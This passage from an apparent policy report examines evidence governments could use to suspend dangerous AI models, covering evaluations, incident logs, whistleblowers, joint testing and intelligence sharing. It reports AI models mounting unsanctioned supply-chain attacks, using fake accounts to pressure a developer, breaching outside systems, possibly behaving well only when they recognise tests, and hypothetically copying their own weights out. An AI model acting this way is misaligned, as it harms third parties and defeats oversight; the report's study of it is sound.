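- The network had automated defenses but no security team watching it, so the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection or do lasting damage.
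- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search.

The safeguards matter a great deal for a model on public sale. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help. It did not refuse about one in twelve, and an attacker can try again. A thief who stole the weights might be able to remove the safeguards, and AISI's test would then be the better guide.

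AISI describes the result as a lower bound and thinks even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A failed capability test therefore shows only that the testers did not get the model to succeed with the time and money they spent.

The choice of test also affects how dangerous a model appears. The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges graded "Hard" and none of those graded "Elite". A minister who heard only about Zero Energy would think the model nearly unstoppable, while one who heard only about the Elite challenges might think it harmless. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which discusses the British government's own efforts to find flaws in public code, the government's technology department and cyber security center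 warned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

### From ability to imminent harm

Even with a perfect capability test, officials could not predict whether or when harm would occur. Harm also depends on someone trying to cause it, or the model attempting it unprompted, and on that attempt getting past every remaining defense.

Suppose officials in Arden, the invented country that wanted to suspend a model after the seaport attacks, are now worried about the power grid. They see a 20 percent chance that a capable criminal group will try to use the model against the grid in the next two weeks. If the group tries, they see a 10 percent chance that it gets past the safeguards, and if it does, a 30 percent chance that the attack succeeds despite the grid's defenders. Multiplying these gives a 0.6 percent chance of a successful attack.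 With the losses and costs of the earlier example, that is too low to justify even the $20 billion suspension, which required a 2 percent chance.

Then someone publishes a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards. The 10 percent rises to nearly 100 percent, and the probability of a successful attack rises to about 6 percent. Suspending the model is now worthwhile, even though it is no more capable than before.

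A capability lasts as long as the model does, so officials cannot tell from a test score which week to act. For that they need evidence that changes from week to week, such as a new way around the safeguards, theft of the model, or signs that a particular group is preparing an attack. Testing beforehand still saves time, because once such evidence appears, nobody has to argue about whether the model can do the damage.

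But waiting for that sign is risky because an intrusion can be quick. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to compromise Zero Energy.

### What a model tends to do

Tendency tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. They are most relevant to loss of control. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. Testers gave GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. They were most concerned about supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build into their own products. Other AI models simulated the entire setting, so no real system was at risk.

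GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found such unsanctioned activity more often with GPT-6 Astra than with two earlier OpenAI models.

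AISI chose the scenarios because models had misbehaved in similar ones, and it turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the 29 percent figure is not an estimate of how many customers' sessions would end in an attack. It is more useful for comparing models in the same scenarios than for predicting how often any of them will do harm in ordinary use.

There is also evidence that models do such things outside simulations. In another AISI exercise, which had a working internet connection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.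 The two rates are not comparable because the models and conditions differed, but the similar behavior makes it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as an artifact of the simulation.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence of safety

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved them or they had recognized that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The danger has fallen if training explains the change, but models that recognized the test might still misbehave in real use, and their good results would be weak evidence that they won't.

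A clean test result is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize the tests. Suppose officials see a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their tests, and a dangerous model that does not recognize the tests passes only 10 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would never recognize the tests, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 1 percent. But if it would recognize them 80 percent of the time and then behave perfectly, it would pass 82 percent of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 8 percent, well above a 2 percent threshold for suspension.

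Tests can also miss rare behavior even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. If a model does something dangerous once in every thousand tasks, a test of 43 runs will miss it about 96 percent of the time. A busy commercial model might perform a thousand tasks in less than a minute, so behavior this rare could still occur often in use.

Models' visible reasoning, the text in which they work through a task, is also becoming a less reliable guide for overseers.

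A bad test result is usually stronger evidence than a clean one, since a safe model has little reason to break into a stranger's computer. A bad result can still mislead, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may attack a target that it would leave alone if it identified the target as real. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that attacks real companies whenever it misidentifies them as simulated is also dangerous.

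### Incident records and the developer's logs

A real incident avoids many of these doubts because the harm has happened. Only this kind of evidence could support an emergency order under the House kill-switch bill. Victims and network operators can record the damage without the developer's help, sometimes within hours. But investigators usually need the developer's logs to learn what the model's actions were aimed at and whether it has done the same thing elsewhere.

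A developer can miss incidents in its own testing, as Anthropic did in 2026. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and in July disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. In August, staff came across them while gathering records for the evaluation group METR and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's records since January.

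The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This search provides much better evidence than the July one, though Claude might share blind spots with the models whose work it was checking.

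If a developer tells a government that it searched its logs and found nothing, the government should ask which logs were searched, how, and who chose them. Even a complete search covers only the machines the developer can monitor, so it would miss a stolen copy running on someone else's hardware.

### What staff can disclose

Employees may know things that no test can measure, for example that a manager overruled a warning, that last month's repair did not work, or that the company has a much more capable model in-house. What they know is some of the best available evidence about whether a developer *will* contain a system, as opposed to whether it can, and they can report it to an official in a single phone call.

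California's Senate Bill 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Their reports may still be inaccurate. An engineer may have seen one alarming experiment and missed the follow-up that explained it, or may have quarreled with the company. Silence is also weak evidence of safety, because people with valuable shares and strict confidentiality agreements have good reasons to keep quiet.

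Officials can often use a disclosure without trusting the person who makes it. If an engineer reports that the monitoring software was off for three days in March, officials can demand that month's records. A three-day gap in them would confirm the account, whatever the engineer's motives.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Governments will often receive a developer's summary of all this evidence, together with an outsider's opinion of it. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the danger from misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models it had on July 15 was low, up from "very low" in its February report. The argument resembles a safety case. Anthropic holds that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned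 without its noticing, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

On October 20, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

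Why a model is judged safe matters to a government as much as the judgment itself. If the model is safe because it cannot do much harm, that is no reassurance about more capable models, and Anthropic has released new models since July. Good safeguards might have protected against the newer models too.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic concedes part of this, listing among the report's limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. The two organizations agree on the most likely answer but differ on how much confidence the evidence can support.

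Some of the reviewers' doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A government that had only the public report would probably have overestimated the monitoring, however carefully it read the report. Even the public version discloses a case, discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

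Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a foreign government might reasonably give less weight to a favorable opinion that the developer had the power to suppress.

The review would not justify an emergency shutdown, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low. But a government with a 2 percent threshold could not tell from the review whether the risk exceeded it. "Low" can mean a 0.1 percent chance or a 3 percent chance, and reviewers who doubt that the methods would detect a higher risk cannot easily say which.

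### Models that only the developer has seen

An outside tester can examine a model only after the developer provides access. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17. AISI's results became public on December 1, so governments that had no part in the testing and no private channel to the UK government would have learned of them 18 days after testing ended.

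Before such a test, the developer may be the only one that knows what a model can do. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model, but the company chose when to announce this and what to include. Developers also use unreleased models for their own research, which may give those models access to valuable code and computing power. Anthropic's August report covers "Model 2", which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Because Model 2 was internal, no customer could have reported an incident with it.

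*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that METR ran in early 2026 of the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and gave up its veto over their published risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

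With greater access, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about a different danger, AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15.

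Governments could not fully check that judgment either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. A government that obtained all the removed evidence might be just as unsure what to make of it as researchers at METR and Anthropic were, because much of it was open to several interpretations.

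## How several national institutes could reach one assessment

A government that doubts what a foreign developer says about a model will want its own experts to examine it. If several governments do this separately, their findings may not be comparable. Ten governments already belong to a network that works on this problem, though its founders did not design it for emergencies.

### The International Network

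The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations".

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects a focus on the science of measuring AI. Britain became coordinator, which involves helping to shape this work. The announcement mentions no power to call an urgent meeting or start a joint test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*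 (2026), an account of the Network's July meeting in Seoul, doesn't mention any emergency function either. In a crisis the members could use their existing contacts, but they would have to improvise everything else.

The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, takes part in the Network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). China is not a member, and language like this makes an invitation unlikely. China could therefore easily dismiss a finding by the Network because it had no part in making it.

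Chinese and Western experts do work together outside the Network. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It also found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, also chairs the European Union's scientific panel on AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such experts could carry technical questions between Beijing and Brussels, though they don't speak for any government.

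### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint tests. In each, the members mainly wanted to learn how to test together and did not aim to judge whether a model was safe.

| Published | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School math, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Reading scores from 73.3 to 82.7 |
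| February 2025 | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; Britain for hacking | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | AI grader and human reviewers differed on up to 18.9 percent of answers in a language |
| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | Unnamed | Agents' conduct in nine languages, hacking | Two AI graders differed from human reviewers on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks |

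The three teams met weekly during the pilot, which ran from October to November 2024. They chose a model that anyone can download and public tests that were already too easy for it. Even so, their first scores on grade-school math problems ranged from 89.9 percent in Singapore to 96.4 percent in the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

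The gap on the reading test had another cause, which was that each team had written its own instructions for the model. The Americans spent more time on theirs and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. If governments had agreed on a trigger of 80, the same model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two.

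For the February 2025 exercise, members translated about 6,000 prompts. An AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the most disagreement in Japanese. Often a model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader had judged the answer acceptable because of the warning. Differences in national law also caused problems. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's poetry was no longer a valid test in Canada, where his copyright had expired in 2016.

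The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which act through software tools, and reviewers found the agents' actions harder to grade than written answers. They debated, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reviewer might see harm in a series of actions where another saw none. In most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than people.

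Two official accounts of that exercise contradict each other about what happened when testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at hacking tasks and Model F did not. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports the reverse. No decision depended on the result, but in an emergency, ministers in two countries could receive opposite findings from the same joint test.

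The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has not said how long the work on its two 2025 exercises took. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts at the start of the February hacking tests saved time afterward. But the full report on the language tests came out in June, four months after the summary.

### What the July 2026 guidance settles

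The members completed their first joint guidance in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It asks them to:

- state what they want to measure before they start;
- refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another;
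- run each question several times and report the uncertainty;
- check AI graders against human judgments on a sample;
- keep full logs, with the model version, the company serving it, and whether its safeguards were on.

With such records, the teams in the 2024 pilot could have found the cause of their math gap much sooner.

But the guidance leaves out the tests that matter most in an emergency. It excludes tests of agents, of what a model tends to do, of safeguards, and of how much a model helps a person with a task, as well as the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also suit agents. The British institute's attack on the Zero Energy network was a test of agents, and its simulations of supply-chain attacks tested what a model tends to do. Ten governments could follow the guidance fully and still have no common method for either kind of test. The Network plans to work on agents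 next.

The members have not agreed on how much evaluators should share, which they listed as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as test sets on hacking or biological weapons. An institute that wanted to repeat another's hacking test would then need a private way to obtain it.

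### Agreeing on a question and getting access

Suppose Arden and Belmar, the invented countries with the hacked seaports, ask a third country, Corrin, to help them judge whether the model could attack again. If the three governments ask their institutes whether the model is dangerous, each institute will answer a different question. The governments could instead ask whether this version of the model, with its public safeguards on and $1,000 of computing per attempt, can take control of a copy of the ports' software. The institutes would have to define "take control" before anyone saw a result. France's institute recommends that evaluators first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For Arden and Belmar, that decision is whether to suspend the model for two weeks.

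All three institutes then need the same access, which means the same model version, safeguard settings, logs and budget. That was easy in the Network's 2024 pilot because Llama's weights were public. With a closed model, the developer or the developer's home government can shut an institute out, and that institute can then only comment on the others' work.

Institutes may think they are testing the same model when they are testing different versions. The Network's guidance warns that different companies can serve one model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. If the institutes have the weights, they can check that their copies match by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file that change when any part of the file changes. If they can reach the model only over the internet, they have to trust whoever is serving it.

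### Why three matching results may count as one

Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model always fails the institutes' test, and a safe model fails it 10 percent of the time because of testing errors. A failed test is therefore ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. One failed test raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

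If the model fails at three institutes whose mistakes are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 1,000, and the probability of danger rises to about 91 percent. But the institutes might all use the same test program. If 10 percent of safe models fail at each institute, 8 percent because of a flaw in the shared program, then about 8 percent of safe models fail at all three. The combined ratio is then only 12.5, and the probability of danger is about 11 percent.

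Under the earlier thresholds of 2 percent for suspension and 50 percent for permanent closure, officials who mistook three runs of one test for three separate confirmations would permanently close a model that they should only suspend.

Shared flaws are common in practice. In the hacking part of the July 2025 exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia all used an implementation of one benchmark that CAISI had written. The models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A fault in a shared task could make it look too hard in all three sets of tests, and the results would agree. If another institute had rerun an exact copy of Zero Energy, it would have reproduced the setup error that gave the models extra access. An AI grader that marks too leniently will do so in every country that uses it, and a model that recognizes a test in one laboratory will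 probably recognize it in others.

Repeating the same test is still useful because it catches local mistakes, such as the one in Singapore's first math score. To find out whether the test itself is sound, an institute has to build a different one, with its own code, prompts and graders. If the two tests disagree, nobody knows at first whether the difference comes from the model or the tests. The institutes could limit this problem by first running one short shared test to confirm that they have the same model and working equipment. Each could then test the agreed question in its own way.

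### Error ranges and dissent

The reading scores from Britain and the United States differed by 9.4 points in the 2024 pilot, although their margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The margins covered only the chance variation that a team would see if it repeated its own test. They left out the effect of the choice of instructions, which was much larger. A joint report that gave either margin would have greatly understated the uncertainty, and a range from 73 to 83 would have reflected it better.

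A single attempt can also mislead. In the July 2025 hacking tests, Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so five is a sensible minimum for similar tests.

Some disagreement will remain after the institutes have checked everything. Suppose Arden's and Belmar's institutes each put the chance of a second attack at 10 percent and Corrin's puts it at 1 percent. The average is 7 percent, which none of them believes. A joint report would be more useful if it gave each estimate, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it. A minister who would act if the chance were 5 percent or more could then see that the decision depends on whether Corrin's institute is right.

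In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations asked AI companies to admit several independent evaluation organizations and let them explain where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff (AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026). National institutes would need their own governments to allow them the same freedom.

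A joint report should also list the cases that the institutes could not classify. The disagreement rates published for the July 2025 exercise leave out tasks that human reviewers marked "NA". This was reasonable because the AI graders had no such option, but in an emergency ministers may need to hear about such cases most.

### Split samples at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, already combines findings from laboratories in different countries. When inspectors send samples away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine them. The OPCW's own laboratory divides each sample and adds controls, some containing a known chemical and some containing none, without telling the designated laboratories which are the real samples. The inspected state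 may keep part of every sample and test it too. The OPCW then compiles the results.

A laboratory earns its designation before any crisis by doing well in regular proficiency tests. In each test, it has 15 days to identify unknown chemicals, and it fails if it reports a chemical that is not there. Each laboratory uses its own staff and instruments, so the laboratories are less likely to make the same mistakes.

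The procedure can be fairly quick. After the attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017, four designated laboratories examined samples from victims. By April 19, the OPCW's director-general had announced that the laboratories had found exposure to sarin or a similar substance. The OPCW also used several laboratories after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018.

Splitting a sample among several laboratories cannot correct a mistake made before the split. Inspectors never reached Khan Shaykhun itself, and Russia objected that nobody could vouch for how some of the samples had been collected and kept. The laboratories could not resolve that objection, no matter how many of them agreed.

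In some ways AI models suit this procedure better than chemicals do. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, and institutes can verify this with a checksum. They could test the suspect model alongside a harmless one and one that researchers had trained to misbehave. If an institute raised an alarm about the harmless model, its findings on the suspect one would be less credible. Institutes could also qualify in advance through regular tests on models whose faults the organizers already know.

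Other parts would be harder to copy. A developer will resist sending its most valuable secret to three foreign laboratories, and many institutes lack the computers to run it. Blind testing may fail because experienced testers can often recognize a model from its style. The larger difference is that sarin is a particular molecule with known properties, so a chemist can compare a sample with a reference, but there is no reference sample of a dangerous AI model. Split testing could establish how a model behaves under certain conditions, but not whether that behavior makes it dangerous enough to stop.

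### From an alert to a restriction in the European Union

The European Union can act for 27 countries without waiting for several laboratories to agree. Articles 90 to 93 of its AI Act set out the route for general-purpose models:

1. A scientific panel sends a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
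2. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. The AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It can appoint outside experts, including panel members, and request access to the model and its source code.
4. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the Act, an alert requires only a reasoned suspicion, while a request to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no separate standard for withdrawing a model, beyond requiring that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

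The panel has up to 60 experts. None may be an employee or contractor of a model provider, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These safeguards protect the panel from commercial pressure, but the Act lets the Commission take action based on one evaluation, without requiring a second team to repeat it. A government outside the EU would have to decide how far to trust that single result.

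The route is also very new. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own full investigative powers began in August 2026. But it appointed the panel only on June 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The panel first met in person on November 23. Uuk reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but the Commission does not appear to have restricted any model by this route.

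The Act sets no deadline for completing an evaluation. Before imposing a measure, the Commission normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the European market, so a developer could comply and continue training the same model in Texas.

### The UN's scientific panel

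The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the only intergovernmental scientific panel on AI in which China and the United States could both claim a stake. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments. The members include scientists from both countries and serve in a personal capacity.

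Their main task is to summarize existing research in one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. They can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI and gives them no right to enter a laboratory, obtain a model or demand a developer's logs. They could not run an emergency assessment, and a body that reports annually would struggle even to review one during a two-week suspension.

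The panel could do more before an emergency. Its members could propose common definitions of the behaviors that governments fear, or describe what a credible joint test should contain. In an emergency, governments could recruit individual members to observe while national institutes test the model. An observer from China could confirm that the testers followed the agreed procedure, even if China's own institute never got access to the model.

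## Sharing secret intelligence about an AI system

Safety institutes can test a model only if they know it exists and someone gives them access. Intelligence agencies do not need the developer's consent, so they may be the first to learn of a hidden model, a theft the developer has not noticed, or a warning the developer's managers ignored. But they can rarely tell other governments how they got the information, and a government asked to shut down a system its hospitals use will want evidence beyond another country's claim.

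### What intelligence can add to testing

An intelligence agency could use an informant or an intercepted email to learn the kind of thing a whistleblower might disclose, even if nobody at the company is willing to speak publicly or to a regulator.

Agencies may also detect the theft of a model's weights before the victim does. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, and an agency that is already watching a hacking group's servers might see the files arrive.

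Satellites can photograph new substations and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show that a data center is under heavy load. Customs and purchase records can show where chips went. With this evidence, a government could find an undeclared data center, but it could not tell whether its machines were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

Intercepted communications can reveal what people plan to do with a model. In the earlier power-grid example, the probability of a successful attack was only 0.6 percent, partly because officials saw a 20 percent chance that the criminal group would try. If an intercepted message showed that the group had decided to try, the probability would rise to 3 percent, enough to justify a suspension.

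### Why governments hold it back

The first reason to withhold intelligence is to protect its source. If an engineer describes a meeting of five people to a foreign agency and the description leaks, the developer has few suspects. If the source was a tapped phone, the people using it will switch to another. Either way, the agency loses its source during the emergency.

A government that receives intelligence from another state also needs that state's permission before passing it on. US agencies mark some reports "originator controlled" for this purpose. Britain might have an American report that would persuade Japan, but be unable to share it. The rule can even prevent the receiving government from showing a report to its own AI experts, who may lack security clearances.

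Some of the evidence consists of trade secrets. A developer will tell its own government less if it expects foreign institutes, and perhaps its competitors, to see the information. Export rules may also restrict sharing. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, partly to address the risk of AI escaping control. The ministries intend to allow normal international exchanges, but depending on the final wording, the controls could cover technical details that foreign investigators need.

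Finally, others can learn to build or use a capability from the proof that it exists. The most convincing evidence that a model can take over a port's control system is the attack it wrote, and anyone who receives that attack can use it until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Rival laboratories can learn which training method to try from evidence that a new one works. Even knowing only that it succeeded helps them, because they no longer have to wonder whether it can work. This risk makes the United States and China especially reluctant to share evidence with each other, although each would need the other's help to stop a system everywhere.

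### From an intercepted call to a shared warning

Intelligence services avoid some of these problems by writing several versions of a report, each less detailed than the last so that more people can read it. American reports often have a "tear line", and the text below it is a version that readers can detach and pass to people with lower clearance.

Imagine that Arden intercepts a phone call at a developer in Corrin. An engineer tells a colleague that a new model has twice copied its weights to a rented server outside the company, most recently on Tuesday night, and that a manager will not report this until after Friday's launch.

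| Version | Who reads it | What it might contain | What the reader no longer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A few analysts in Arden | The engineer's words, the time and the phone numbers | The speaker's tone, if the call needed translating |
| Internal report | Cleared officials in Arden | "A source with direct access" reports two escapes and a delayed disclosure | Who spoke, how Arden heard it and how sure the speaker sounded |
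| Assessment | Arden's ministers | "Moderate confidence" that the developer has lost control of a model | The number of sources, and the view of one analyst that an engineer made the copies |
| Version for an ally | Senior officials in Belmar | A developer in Corrin has probably had a serious failure of containment | The server, the dates and the manager's decision |
| Public statement | Everyone | Arden has information that raises grave concern | Nearly everything that anyone could check |

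Belmar lacks the facts it would need to notice a mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts a CNN report of such a mistake, on which the Pentagon declined to comment. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. An ally that had received only the conclusion could not have made that check.

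Removing the source from a warning also makes it harder to tell whether several warnings rest on the same evidence. If Arden shares its warning with two allies and both repeat it to Belmar, officials there may think three agencies have independently found the same thing, when all three warnings come from one phone call.

Distrust of the sender can matter more than the quality of the evidence. Suppose Belmar puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.5 percent. Its officials believe that a call like this would certainly happen if the model were dangerous, and would happen 5 percent of the time if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 20, so reading a genuine transcript would raise the probability of danger to about 9 percent, enough to justify a suspension.

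But Belmar has only Arden's summary, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Arden would send such a warning regardless of the facts, through error or to hurt a competitor. This lowers the ratio to about 3 and the probability to about 1.5 percent, below the threshold. Better spying would not help much, because with that much distrust, even perfect evidence would raise the ratio only to 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, and the probability to about 1.6 percent.

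Arden can get around this limit by telling others where to look. It could suggest that Corrin's regulator demand the developer's network records for the whole month, without mentioning the call or Tuesday night. If the records showed two large transfers to an outside server, Corrin would have its own evidence, which it could share freely. This takes time, and the regulator must have the power and the will to demand the records. A sudden request could also alert the developer, which might delete them.

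### The Salisbury expulsions

On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Porton Down, a British government laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. On March 12, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. She cited the identification of the poison, Russia's ability to make it, its record of state-sponsored killings and its view of some defectors as legitimate targets. Two days later Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats.

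France's government spokesman at first said, on March 14, that decisions should wait until the facts were established. The next day, President Macron joined the leaders of Britain, Germany and the United States in stating that there was no plausible alternative explanation. British officials briefed allies in unusual detail. EU leaders endorsed Britain's conclusion on March 22. The United States announced on March 26 that it would expel 60 Russians. By the end of the month, more than two dozen countries and NATO had expelled about 150.

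The OPCW reported on April 12, seventeen days after the main wave of expulsions. Its laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. They did not say who had made or used it, which was outside their task.

So the governments acted on a British judgment that combined laboratory work with secret intelligence, and inspectors later confirmed only the chemistry. On April 3, Porton Down's chief executive said that his laboratory had not established where the agent was made, and that the government had used other sources to reach its conclusion about the origin. The Foreign Office then deleted a tweet claiming that the laboratory had traced the agent to Russia, and Moscow seized on the discrepancy. A minister could damage an AI alert in the same way by crediting a safety institute with a finding that came from an intercept.

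Britain released some of the underlying intelligence only on April 13, after the allies had acted. Its national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, wrote in a letter to NATO that Russia had tested ways of delivering nerve agents, including by putting them on door handles, and that Russian military intelligence had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts as early as 2013.

Governments that agreed on the evidence still made different decisions. Austria endorsed the EU's conclusion but expelled nobody, saying it wanted to keep channels to Moscow open. It had a higher threshold for acting than Germany, which had accepted the same assessment.

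### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

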